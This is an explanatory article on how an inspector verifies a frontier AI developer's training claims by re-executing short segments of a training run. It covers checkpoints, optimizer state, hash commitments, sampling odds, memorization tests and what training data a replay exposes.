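# What an inspector learns by re-executing a segment of a frontier training run

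## How a segment of a training run is re-executed

Replay is a method for checking a developer's account of how it trained an AI model. The developer keeps a record of the training run, and an inspector re-executes a short segment of the run and compares the result with the record. Much of the technical literature calls the developer the "Prover" and the inspector the "Verifier". The method grew out of Proof-of-Learning, a scheme that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 so that a developer could support a claim to own a model by showing the work that went into it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applied the same check to enforcing rules on large training runs, such as a ceiling on total computing or a limit on certain kinds of training data.

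Replay only covers what the developer declares. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared uses of AI chips from ruling out undeclared ones, and replay helps mainly with the declared uses. A developer with a hidden data centre could pass every replay of the run it declared.

### From a training step to a checkpoint

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. Training usually starts from random weights and improves them through a long series of small corrections, called training steps. Each step uses one batch of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words).

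In each step, the machine runs the batch through the model to get a probability for every possible next token. It then computes the loss, a single number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that actually came next. From the loss it computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Finally, the update rule, or optimizer, moves each weight a little in the direction that should lower the loss. Under the simplest rule, a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 0.2 and a learning rate (which scales the correction) of 0.1 becomes 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48.

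Large runs mostly use less plain rules. Adam, a common one, keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight and bases the correction on those. These averages are the optimizer state, and they matter for replay, because two weights with the same value and the same gradient today will move by different amounts if their histories differ. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write the whole step as one function:

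(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the optimizer state, d for the batch, and f for the update with all its settings. Each update depends on earlier steps only through θ and s. Someone who has both from step 500,000, along with the right batches and settings, can continue the run without knowing anything else about the earlier steps. A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything needed to resume at a given step, and developers already save checkpoints routinely during large runs.

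### Why the inspector does not repeat the whole run

The example run is a hypothetical run that trains a model with 1 trillion weights, of which 50 billion are active for any one token. It trains on 20 trillion tokens at 20 million tokens per step, which makes 1 million steps. A standard rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, so the run takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the rate Shavit assumes for one Nvidia H100 chip, the run would take a single chip about 190 years, and chips in real clusters run well below that rate.

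If the run is divided into 10,000 segments of 100 steps each, one segment covers 2 billion tokens and takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly seven chip-days at the same rate. This saving is the economic reason for replaying segments instead of whole runs. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that re-ran everything would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

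Shavit lists four obstacles to a full re-run. Replaying only segments reduces two of them, cost and drift. Drift occurs because rounding differences between machines make two repetitions of the same run gradually diverge. Each replay restarts from a recorded checkpoint, so the differences have only 100 steps to build up. Replaying segments helps much less with the other two obstacles. The developer may refuse to show an inspector its data, weights and settings, and a dishonest developer may be able to construct a second, false record that leads to the same weights.

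### The replay in order

The training transcript is the developer's full record of the run. According to Shavit, it consists of the settings (including the random seed and the loss function), the training data in the order it was used, and the checkpoints.

Before any checking starts, the developer commits to the transcript by handing over a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file. The hash does not reveal the file's content, but it fixes that content, because nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. For a transcript in many pieces, the usual tool is a hash tree, which *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) applied to training records. The developer hashes each piece, then hashes the hashes together, layer by layer, until one root hash remains. The developer can later reveal a single segment and prove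 that it belonged to the committed transcript. With 10,000 segments and a binary tree, that proof takes about 14 further hashes and reveals nothing else of the transcript.

The inspector then draws the segments to check at random. The draw must not come earlier, because a developer that knew it in advance could falsify only the segments that would not be checked. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), a design for outsourced fine-tuning, the auditor draws single steps and replays from the last checkpoint before each one. If there is a checkpoint every 100 steps and the auditor draws step 250, the auditor loads the checkpoint at step 200 and re-executes 50 steps.

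The number of segments an inspector needs to draw depends on how many a cheating developer has falsified. Berghoff calculates that if *a* of *m* segments are false and the inspector draws *v* at random, the chance of missing every false one is roughly exp(−*av*/*m*). In the example run, with 1,000 false segments out of 10,000, thirty draws leave the developer about a 5 percent chance of avoiding detection. With 100 false segments, the same confidence takes 300 draws, or 3 percent of the run's computing. With a single false segment, 300 draws have only a 3 percent chance of finding it. Random replay is therefore good at exposing large-scale falsification but likely to miss one short, targeted intervention.

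The next step is to load the starting checkpoint, and the developer will care where that happens. Shavit proposes replaying the segment in a trusted cluster, an environment that both parties trust and that has no connection to outside networks. The developer first gives the inspector only hashes of the files. At the time of the check, it brings the files themselves into the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes. The inspector learns whether the check succeeded without ever handling the files. Baker and colleagues still list building small clusters that rival parties can jointly secure as an open infrastructure problem, so this part of the scheme is still a proposal.

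The cluster then feeds the recorded batches through the model in the recorded order, with the recorded settings and seeds, until it reaches the end of the segment.

What remains is to compare the end states. In an exact replay the result must match the recorded one bit for bit, so the inspector needs only to compare two hashes. In a replay within tolerance the result may differ by a small agreed amount, and then the inspector needs a measure of distance. The original Proof-of-Learning check used the plain distance between replayed and recorded end weights. Choi and colleagues use a relative one:

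error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ ÷ ½ (‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

W₀ is the starting checkpoint, W is the recorded end weights, and Ŵ is the replayed end weights. The double bars mean straight-line distance, with each weight as one coordinate. The error is the distance between the two end points divided by their average distance from the start. A segment passes if this error stays below a threshold with high probability, given the randomness of the hardware.

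Suppose a model has only two weights. The segment starts at (0, 0), and the developer recorded that it ended at (3, 4), a distance of 5. The replay ends at (3.03, 4.04), a distance of 5.05. The error is the gap between the two end points, 0.05, divided by the average distance, 5.025, which is about 0.01. If the replay instead ended at (4, 3), which is also 5 from the start, the gap would be 1.41 and the error 0.28. With a threshold of 0.05, the record passes in the first case and fails in the second, although in both cases the weights moved about as far as the developer reported.

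The division matters because weights typically move less per step late in training, once the learning rate has fallen. A fixed distance threshold that suited an early segment could accept almost any result near the end.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients rather than weights, on the ground that clipping and scaling inside the update can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. It calibrates the permitted difference on honest replays across several types of chip. On Qwen3, an open language model, none of the attacks tested passed the check, even with intervals of 2,000 steps.

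### Faithfulness and uniqueness

A passed replay supports faithfulness, meaning that running the declared work produces the declared result. The inspector usually also wants to know that the developer really did the declared work. For that, the declaration also needs uniqueness, meaning that no other feasible history could have produced a declaration that passes. The arithmetic of training does not guarantee uniqueness, because it does not rule out other inputs producing the same result.

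Researchers have produced false transcripts that passed early versions of the test. Choi and colleagues therefore added further checks to the replay. They reported that these checks stopped every attack published by then, but described their methods as "not provably robust". Two years later, Baker and colleagues still considered it an unsolved problem to detect data and code designed to fool partial re-execution.

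### What the experiments have shown so far

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) recently tested the full procedure. Their system has two parts. In the first, a statistical judge, the inspector trains a reference model and checks whether the gradient statistics the developer reports look like those of an honest run. The second part replays ten randomly drawn segments per run, each 50 steps long. The start of each segment, its batch order and its end weights must all match a commitment. The error measure differs slightly from the one above because it divides only by the replay's own movement. A record whose end weights equal its starting weights scores 1 on this measure and 2 on that of Choi and colleagues, so a threshold from one paper does not carry over to the other.

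The main experiment covered 1,620 runs. Some were honest, and the others had tampered gradients, had corrupted training data or skipped part of the training. The system rejected every run with tampered gradients or corrupted data. Its F1 score, which combines the share of bad runs caught with the share of rejections that were justified, ranged from 0.906 to 0.976 across the three kinds of network (the maximum is 1). It rejected 4.4 percent of honest runs on one of them, an image classifier, and none on the other two.

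The runs it missed were ones in which part of the training had never taken place. When 10 percent of the training was missing, between 31 and 47 percent of runs passed; at 30 percent, 2 to 4 percent passed, and at 50 percent, none did. Most of these misses were due to chance, since ten draws all miss a missing tenth about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 29 draws would catch 95 percent of these runs. In one other case, the inspector did replay a segment in which only 35 of the 50 steps were genuine, but the error of 0.58 was still below that inspector's tolerance of 0.65. The tolerance was this loose because some operations on the image classifier do not repeat exactly on the same type of chip, and the system sets its tolerance at ten times the largest error seen in honest replays.

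Nearly all the useful results came from the replay. The statistical judge could not tell runs with missing work from honest ones. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mainly because of the reference run the judge needs, while replaying the ten segments took less than a second and a half. Only the replay is relevant to a frontier developer, because no inspector will train a reference model of that size. Nguyen and colleagues left the ledger that was to hold the commitments out of their experiments, and they did not test opponents who adapt to the check.

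The networks in these experiments had between 100,000 and 500,000 weights. The example run's model is two million times larger than the largest of them. Other tests used larger models. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2 with 124 million weights and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Liu and Sharma reached 2 billion weights on two chips, replaying 1 percent of the steps during training, with a slowdown of at most 19 percent. They describe their system as the first of its kind demonstrated on language models of a billion weights or more with practical overhead. The example run's model is still 500 times larger, and results from two chips are weak evidence of how thousands would behave.

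### What goes into the replay

Three of these works spell out what the inspector's machine needs, and their lists are not the same.

| Input | Berghoff | Choi and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at start and end | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Optimizer state | Yes, where the optimizer has one | Not named in the transcript | Yes |
| Data | Hash of every item, plus the indices used in each segment | The ordered data | Dataset fixed beforehand, plus batch indices |
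| Randomness | Seeds, and the generator's state where needed | Seeds | State of the random changes made to training images |
| Architecture | Layers, neurons per layer, storage order of the weights | Choice of model | Fixed beforehand |
| Loss, optimizer, other settings | Listed one by one | Listed as hyperparameters | Fixed beforehand |
| Software and hardware | Not listed | "Possibly" | Not listed |

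The middle column probably leaves out the optimizer state for brevity. Shavit also writes "weight checkpoints", but adds in a footnote that they should include the optimizer state if the optimizer is one like Adam. Without that state, the replay would start from the right weights but update them incorrectly.

The sources disagree on the bottom row. Berghoff holds that the items on his list determine the result completely. This is true mathematically, but the image classifier in SciCheck showed that it does not hold on actual chips. Su and colleagues, who deliberately replay across different chips, also require the developer and the inspector to fix the numerical configuration in advance. All three lists in the table assume that the data exist before the segment begins, which is not the case in reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data as it goes.

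The lists leave open how much of this an inspector learns. Each item raises three questions: whether the replay machine must hold it, whether the inspector sees it, and whether the inspector can work it out anyway. The answers can differ widely, as they do for the architecture. The machine needs the architecture to run even a single step, but the inspector need not see it if the cluster reports only whether the replay succeeded. Even then, an inspector who knows that a segment of the example run contains 2 billion tokens, and who can estimate from the running time that it took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, can divide the operations by the tokens and then by six to get 50 billion active weights.

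## Weights and optimizer state

The weights are the part of a checkpoint a thief would want most, but in a large run they usually make up half of it or less. Most of the rest is optimizer state, whose contents depend on the update rule.

### Why the weights alone do not suffice

*Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* (2025) describes AdamW as the de facto optimizer for large language models. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced it as a modification of Adam. In its current form, which *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) sets out, the machine performs these operations at step t for each weight θ with gradient g:

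mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ ÷ (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ ÷ (1 − β₂ᵗ)

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ηₜ × [m̂ₜ ÷ (√v̂ₜ + ε) + λθₜ₋₁]

Here m is a running average of the gradient, and v is a running average of its square. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how much of the old average is kept at each step. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first, and the third line corrects for that. In the last line, η is the learning rate, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and λ is the weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

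Suppose that late in a run the saved averages for one weight are m = 0.001 and v = 0.000001, because its recent gradients were all close to 0.001. The next batch gives a gradient of −0.001, and the decay rates are 0.9 and 0.95. The new m is 0.9 × 0.001 − 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0008, while v stays at 0.000001, whose square root is 0.001. Ignoring weight decay, the weight decreases by 0.0008 / 0.001 = 0.8 times the learning rate.

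Now suppose the replay machine has the right weight but starts with fresh averages. Then m is −0.0001, which the first-step correction scales to −0.001, and the corrected v is again 0.000001. The weight moves by +1 learning rate, in the opposite direction from the original run, even though the data and settings are the same.

The influence of the missing averages fades, and after 50 steps the old values would contribute only about 0.5 percent of m and 8 percent of v. By then, however, the replay has computed every gradient after the first from weights that differ from the original run's. A check for an exact match fails at the first step, and a check that allows some tolerance may fail too, so an honest developer that supplied only weights could fail the inspection.

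A dishonest developer could also falsify the averages. If the inspector compares only the weights at the end of a segment, false averages saved with the weights would go unchecked, and the next segment would start from them. They would push the weights in a direction that no declared data caused, and a correct replay of that next segment would reproduce the push. Su and colleagues therefore also compare the replayed and recorded optimizer states, although they place attacks aimed directly at the optimizer state outside the scope of their work. The check is easier in an exact replay, because one hash can cover both the weights and the optimizer state.

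The name "AdamW" can also refer to more than one calculation. In Loshchilov and Hutter's original formula, the base learning rate multiplies only the gradient term, while in the current formula it also multiplies the weight decay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical weight decay for language models. With that value and a learning rate of 0.0001, the current formula shrinks each weight by 0.001 percent per step, while the original, with its schedule multiplier at 1, would shrink it by 10 percent. The replay machine has to use the same version as the developer.

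### Muon keeps one average

Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, have trained large models with a newer rule called Muon. Muon keeps only one running average, the momentum, and updates each matrix of weights as a unit. It replaces the momentum matrix with its "matrix sign", which keeps the directions in the matrix but gives them all the same strength. *Memory-Efficient Subspace Optimization with Residual Correction* (2026) points out that the momentum is still as large as the weight matrix.

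Re-executing a step requires the saved optimizer state as much with Muon as with AdamW. For a matrix with a single entry, the matrix sign is plus or minus one. With the numbers from the example, the saved momentum becomes 0.0008 and the weight decreases by the learning rate. If the momentum starts from zero instead, it becomes −0.0001 and the weight increases by the learning rate.

AdamW treats each weight separately, so one wrong average at first disturbs only one weight. Under Muon, one wrong entry can change the update of every weight in the matrix, so an error spreads faster in a larger matrix. The replay must also divide the weights into the same matrices as the original run. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), for example, splits the attention mechanism's query weights into smaller blocks before applying Muon, and reports better results than with the undivided matrix.

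Some models are trained with more than one optimizer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using Muon for most of the model and AdamW for the embedding (the table that turns each token into numbers), the prediction head and some smaller parts. A checkpoint of such a model holds one running average for each weight that Muon updates and two for each weight that AdamW updates, so the machine re-executing the segment needs a record of which optimizer updates which weights.

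### The rest of the checkpoint

Several smaller items also carry over from one step to the next:

- The step counter enters the correction in AdamW's third line, and the schedules depend on it too. If the machine restored both averages in the example but restarted the counter at 1, the weight would move by −1.79 learning rates instead of −0.8.
- The states of the random-number generators determine any random choices in the rest of the segment, such as which connections the training code switches off for a step. A seed alone suffices only if the machine can work out how many numbers the run had already drawn.
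- The data-loader position marks the next item to read. With a complete list of batches it follows from the step number, but a loader that shuffles text in a buffer or cuts documents into pieces also has leftovers to save.
- Router biases occur in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. Some training code adjusts a bias for each expert after every step, so that no expert gets too many tokens. The gradient does not produce these adjustments, so they are easy to overlook. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes load balancing without an auxiliary loss, the kind of method in which such biases usually appear.
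- The loss scale is a factor by which some low-precision training code multiplies the loss, so that small gradients do not round to zero. The code may change the factor during the run, and it may skip a step whose numbers overflow.

All of this is very small compared with the weights, but leaving out a single item can still prevent an exact replay. A wrong bias could send tokens to different experts, and a skipped step could shift every later update.

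### How large the checkpoint is

In the example run, the model has 1 trillion weights. The machine computes with a 16-bit copy, which takes 2 bytes per weight, or 2 TB. Training code commonly also keeps a 32-bit copy, called the master weights, because many updates are too small to register in 16 bits. That copy takes 4 TB. AdamW's two averages, at 32 bits each, take another 8 TB. The machine therefore holds 14 TB between steps. The saved file can be 12 TB, because the machine can recreate the 16-bit copy by rounding the master weights.

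Other choices change the total considerably:

| Update rule and storage | 16-bit weights | Master weights | Averages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 32-bit averages | 2 TB | 4 TB | 8 TB | 14 TB |
| AdamW, 16-bit averages | 2 TB | 4 TB | 4 TB | 10 TB |
| AdamW, 8-bit averages | 2 TB | 4 TB | 2 TB | 8 TB |
| Muon, 32-bit average | 2 TB | 4 TB | 4 TB | 10 TB |

Each row of this table represents a plausible run. *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* describes AdamW's normal state as two 32-bit averages and reports that an established 8-bit method cuts their memory roughly fourfold. *Dion3* (2026) describes Moonshot's success with Muon at the trillion-weight scale, the size of the example model.

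*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from late 2024, was trained with 8-bit arithmetic in both the forward and backward passes. In tests on smaller models, this reduced accuracy by less than 0.25 percent in relative terms compared with 16-bit training. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) adds that the embedding, output head, expert routing, normalization and attention kept their original precision. However, developers can choose the precision of the arithmetic separately from that of the stored state. An 8-bit working copy would save the example run at most 1 TB, while the master weights and averages could stay as large as before. The 14 TB figure is therefore reasonable for a conventional AdamW run but too high for one that stores its state more compactly.

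### Memory sets the size of the replay cluster

At the ideal rate, a single H100 could do the arithmetic of one segment in about a week if it had enough memory. But an H100 has 80 GB, and the weights and optimizer state take up 14 TB, which would fill 175 chips. Storing a gradient for every weight adds 4 TB at 32 bits and raises the number to 225 chips, and the intermediate results of each forward pass need memory as well. At the ideal rate, 225 chips would finish one segment in about 45 minutes and thirty segments in less than a day. An inspector who replays a few dozen segments therefore needs hundreds of chips mainly for their memory.

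Memory also limits the choice of optimizer for much smaller models. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), full training of a model with 7 billion weights fit in memory under Muon but not under Adam when each chip held a complete copy. The developers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash avoided Adam for their large embedding tables because its state would have taken too much memory.

An inspector could use fewer chips. AdamW uses its averages only once per step, so an inspector who can wait may keep them in ordinary server memory and move them to the chips in pieces. Using chips with more memory also reduces the number needed. About 94 chips with 192 GB each, the most memory per chip that Su and colleagues used, would hold the same 18 TB.

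Storage is a problem for the developer too. Shavit lists transcript storage among the running costs of verification and expects that a single checkpoint may take terabytes. In the example run, 10,000 checkpoints of 12 TB add up to 120 petabytes. Su and colleagues found that keeping evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage and transmission by a factor of 1,996 on Qwen3. With a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, the example run would need only about 6 petabytes, but each replay would take 20 times as long, or about 140 chip-days.

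An inspector can also estimate the number of weights from the size of the checkpoint file. If the file is 12 TB and the inspector knows that the developer used AdamW with 32-bit storage, dividing by 12 bytes per weight gives 1 trillion weights. If the developer used Muon instead, the same file could hold 1.5 trillion. A developer can hide the number by padding the file.

### What the holder of a checkpoint gains

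Even files in a trusted cluster could leak, and what a holder would gain depends on which parts got out.

Given the model's architecture, the weights are enough to run the model or train it further, and they account for most of its value for commercial use and misuse. Organisations routinely adapt open-weight models to their own data with a fresh optimizer, whose running averages build up again within a few dozen steps. The optimizer state lets the holder continue the original run exactly, which an inspector needs to do but a thief mostly doesn't. Together with a neighbouring checkpoint, it also helps the holder estimate the learning rate.

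A partial copy is much less useful. Large models do not fit on one chip, so each chip holds only a shard of the weights. Shavit notes that a single shard is useless to an inspector who does not know the others. Someone who copied the memory of one chip out of 225 would get less than half a percent of the example model.

The value of a stolen checkpoint also depends on the stage of training. At step 10,000, the example model has seen 200 billion tokens, 1 percent of its data, so a thief with that checkpoint saves 1 percent of the computing. A thief with the checkpoint from step 990,000 could finish the run in less than two chip-years at the ideal rate, compared with about 190 for the whole run. The final checkpoint needs no further pre-training, though developers usually put a model through more training before they release it. No later segment of the pre-training run starts from the final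 checkpoint, so a replay needs it only for the comparison at the end, where a hash may be enough.

Random selection of segments makes it hard to keep late checkpoints out of a replay. With thirty draws, the chance that at least one falls in the last tenth of the run is about 96 percent. If the developer could exclude late segments, it could use them for undeclared training with no risk of a replay. The cluster therefore has to be secure enough for a nearly finished model, even if most draws involve less valuable checkpoints.

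The optimizer state also contains a rough record of recent data. With the decay rates from the example, m mostly reflects the last 10 steps and v the last 20, or 200 million and 400 million tokens. With the 0.999 that Loshchilov and Hutter list as the default for β₂, v would reach back about 1,000 steps. The averages are large for parts of the network that received large gradients in that period. If an expert receives no tokens for a while, its averages shrink at a known rate. So do the averages for the embedding row of a rare token that does not appear, provided the model does not also use that table for its predictions. Someone holding the optimizer state could therefore learn that an unusual word or a particular script had not occurred recently, which would reveal something about the data mixture but little about the text itself. This conclusion comes from the formula, not from an experiment.

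### Checking known text against checkpoints

Weights also carry traces of the data that shaped them, and Choi and colleagues turned these traces into a test for inspectors. They observed that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. Their measure compares the loss on a text d with the average loss on validation text, which the developer has kept out of training:

M(d, W) = average validation loss under W − loss on d under W

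The test measures how much M, the validation loss minus the loss on a given text, rises from one checkpoint to the next. Suppose the validation loss falls from 3.00 to 2.95 over a segment, while the loss on one text falls from 3.10 to 2.80. M then goes from −0.10 to 0.15, a rise of 0.25. The model's general improvement accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.30 fall in loss on that text.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, just under one pass through the data. On average, M for each segment's text peaked at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, then declined gradually. They then examined three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. Pythia was suitable because its developer, EleutherAI, had published the checkpoints and the exact order of the data. The effect also appeared in these models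 and was clearer in the larger ones.

The effect also depended on the stage of training. In the smallest Pythia model it faded towards the end, and the values for recent text and validation text overlapped closely in the last 18 checkpoints. In the model with 1 billion weights, it was still clear at the last few checkpoints. Choi and colleagues link the fading to the shrinking learning rate. The trend with size suggests that late checkpoints of a frontier model would show the effect, but the example model has a thousand times as many weights as the 1-billion-weight model.

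The inspector checks the declared order of the data by counting how many texts from a segment show a larger rise than the median for all the training data. If the declared order were false, each text would have an even chance of exceeding that median, and 70 or more in a sample of 100 would do so only about once in 25,000 cases. A sample of 1 percent of the data was enough to see the effect, and sometimes 0.1 percent was enough.

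A related calculation gives an upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. Skipped text behaves like validation text, so a tenth of it should score in the lowest tenth of the validation range. If 5 percent of a segment's texts score that low, the developer skipped at most about half of the segment. In simulations with 0, 5, 50 and 95 percent of the data missing, this limit was close to the true value for honest GPT-2 segments. For the Pythia model with 1 billion weights, it stayed at about 5 percent on honest segments even with 5,000 steps between checkpoints. It was too loose to be useful for the smallest model.

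The test also exposes some false checkpoints. When the researchers joined two GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint, the model's memorization of earlier segments stopped at the join. When they interpolated between real checkpoints, the resulting false ones had normal-looking validation loss but lacked the pattern of recent memorization.

With a 1 percent sample, the new tests take about 1.3 percent as much arithmetic as the original training, because computing a loss takes less arithmetic than a full training step. In the example run, that is as much as replaying about 133 segments. The tests cover every segment, which thirty random replays cannot do. They do not need the optimizer state, but the cluster has to load the weights of all 10,000 checkpoints, which total 20 petabytes in 16-bit form.

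The most important limit is that the inspector can only test text that it or the cluster already has. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50 percent more data of the same kind to a GPT-2 segment, the memorization test did not detect it. The larger movement of the weights revealed the addition, and a replay of the segment confirmed it. They also acknowledge that their method misses small additions and so cannot yet detect copyright violations.

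The same limits apply to an outsider who obtains the checkpoints. Someone with a large collection of text, such as a newspaper's archive, could probably find out whether the developer trained on it and roughly when. The evidence for a single article would be weak, since an unrelated text exceeds the median half the time. The dating may be less precise in the example run than in the GPT-2 experiments, because each segment covers one ten-thousandth of the run instead of one-eighteenth.

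### Recovering unknown text

The developer would have a more serious problem if a holder could recover text that the holder did not already have. Models retain some passages to the end of training, and anyone who runs the model may be able to get it to reproduce them. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work by Biderman and colleagues, who measured memorization by whether a model's top prediction matches the next token of the training text. Biderman and colleagues found that memorization early in the run predicted later memorization fairly reliably. An early checkpoint can therefore give some indication of which texts the finished model will retain, even though the checkpoint itself performs poorly.

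The weights are too small to contain the whole training set. If good compression reduces text to about 3 bits per token, the example run's 20 trillion tokens take up 7.5 TB, while the 16-bit weights take up only 2 TB. The weights also have to encode everything else the model can do, so they probably contain far less than a quarter of the text.

The difference between two neighbouring checkpoints, however, is large enough to hold the text of the segment between them. The segment's 2 billion tokens compress to about 0.75 GB, while the difference is a file of up to 2 TB, more than 2,000 times as large. Any protection for the text comes from mixing, because each step adds up the effects of 20 million tokens, and a segment consists of a hundred such steps, each starting from slightly different weights. This probably makes the text very hard to separate, but it doesn't prove that nobody can do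 it. Saving checkpoints more often weakens the protection. If the developer saved one at every step, each difference would depend on only 20 million tokens.

The replay experiments do not establish how much training text could be recovered from the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints. Choi and colleagues assume that the inspector may see the weights and data and will keep them secret, and leave confidentiality to future work. Su and colleagues state that their protocol provides no data privacy during a dispute. Until someone measures the leakage at a realistic scale, a developer has good reason to treat such a pair of checkpoints as being as sensitive as the data used in training between them. Withholding the end checkpoint does not prevent the comparison, because the replay machine produces a nearly identical checkpoint at the end of the segment.

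## Training data batches and their order

The training data for one segment take up far less space than a checkpoint. In the example run, a segment's 2 billion tokens take up 8 GB at 4 bytes each, while the saved weights and optimizer state take up 12 TB. But the data are much easier to interpret than the weights, because anyone with the right vocabulary table can turn the tokens back into text.

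### What the replay machine reads

Before training, a program called a tokenizer replaces each piece of text with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The replay starts from these numbers and needs neither the original text nor the tokenizer, so a developer could disguise the numbers before handing them over.

The numbers come in sequences of a fixed length. Documents vary in length, so the training code joins them end to end, puts a separator token after each one, and cuts the result into equal windows. Developers call this packing. One example is Open-1B, a small language model that the company Gensyn released with all its training data and their exact order. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that the windows are 4,096 tokens long and the average document is 1,356 tokens. A typical window therefore holds about three documents, and the first and last are often incomplete.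 The scientific and mathematical texts average 6,743 tokens, so many span two or more windows.

The machine also needs the attention mask, the rule that fixes which earlier tokens the model may use when it predicts the next one. A replay with the wrong mask would compute the wrong gradients, even if the tokens were right. Open-1B's mask ignores document boundaries, so the prediction of a recipe's first words can depend on an unrelated computer program earlier in the window. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), the released scripts for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, set no document mask in the main stages but confine attention to a single document in a late stage that trains on long texts.

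Finally, the machine has to load the right windows at each step. With ordinary data loaders, the programs that feed text to the chips, the windows in each step depend on the number of chips, which is a problem for an inspector, whose cluster is usually much smaller than the developer's. Donaghy and colleagues avoided this by defining one numbered list of windows for the whole run. A fixed schedule gives each step a consecutive block of 768 windows at the start, 1,152 for most of the run and 2,304 in the last tenth. Changing the number of chips changes only which chip loads which window. The training code also skipped ten of the 80,957 steps because two batches had produced unusually large gradients, and a replay has to skip the same ten.

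### Supplying the recipe or the finished windows

The lists of data files and one random seed, 42, determine the entire order of Open-1B's training data. One random-number generator picks the source of each document, such as web pages or code. For each source, a second generator shuffles the large files, called shards, that hold its documents, and a third shuffles the documents within each shard. The loader takes the next document from the chosen source and adds it to the stream.

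Anyone with the published corpus can rebuild any batch. To start in the middle of the run, the loader needs a small record of its position, which includes the number of documents it has taken from each source so far. Sharing this record is harmless for an open model. In a confidential run, anyone holding it would learn the exact mixture of all the data up to that point, and the machine re-executing the segment would also need access to the corpus.

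A developer that wants to protect both can instead supply the segment's finished windows. The arithmetic is the same, and only 8 GB of tokens enter the cluster. The commitment then has to cover each segment's windows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a more demanding arrangement in which the developer gives its entire transcript to a data centre that both sides trust. This lets the inspector check almost any property of the run, but it puts the whole corpus in one place.

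### What the replay leaves out

Most of the work on training data happens before the first training step. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a process that began with 252.6 billion web documents. Removing spam, adult content, repetitive pages and text in languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The developers then sorted these by topic and quality into 480 groups, and trained many small trial models on different mixtures to decide how much of each topic to include. The final mix has 3.15 billion web documents, about 1.2 percent of the original number.

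A replay doesn't need the rejected documents, the filters or the trial models, so the developer can keep a good deal of expensive knowledge private. To choose mathematics data for a later stage of Olmo 3's training, the developers tested 25 sources in 80 runs and chose five. The replay data would include those five sources, but not the 20 rejected ones or the test scores. A rival who saw the data could still use the same five sources without repeating the tests.

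The filters are less well hidden. Most pages come from public crawls, so someone who could read one segment's 2 million documents could train a simple classifier to distinguish them from ordinary crawled pages. That classifier would probably be a rough imitation of the developer's filter. Olmo 3's quality filter is itself a simple classifier, trained on examples of good text and 30 GB of ordinary web text. By comparison, one segment of the example run contains about 9 GB of text.

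| Item | Does the replay machine need it? | What could a reader of one segment work out? |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | Yes | The text, given the vocabulary |
| Window boundaries and mask | Yes | The packing method and document lengths |
| Assignment to steps | Yes | The order within the segment |
| Names of the sources | No | Often clear from the text |
| Filters | No | A rough imitation |
| Rejected documents | No | What kinds are missing |
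| Trials of other mixtures | No | Only the mixture that won |

### Why the order matters

A replay needs the order of the batches as well as a complete list of documents, because each gradient depends on the weights left by the previous step. For example, a model might have a single weight w that starts at 0 and a learning rate of 0.5. Each batch has a target x and gives the gradient w − x. The target is 1 for batch A and 3 for batch B. If A comes first, the weight moves to 0.5 and then to 1.75. If B comes first, it moves to 1.5 and then to 1.25.

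The order of sequences within a batch makes no mathematical difference, because training averages their gradients before updating the weights. On real chips, however, the order of addition can change the last digits of the result, so a replay has to keep the order within a batch if it must match exactly rather than within a tolerance. The order of documents within a single context window has a larger effect, because it changes the predictions themselves whenever attention can cross document boundaries.

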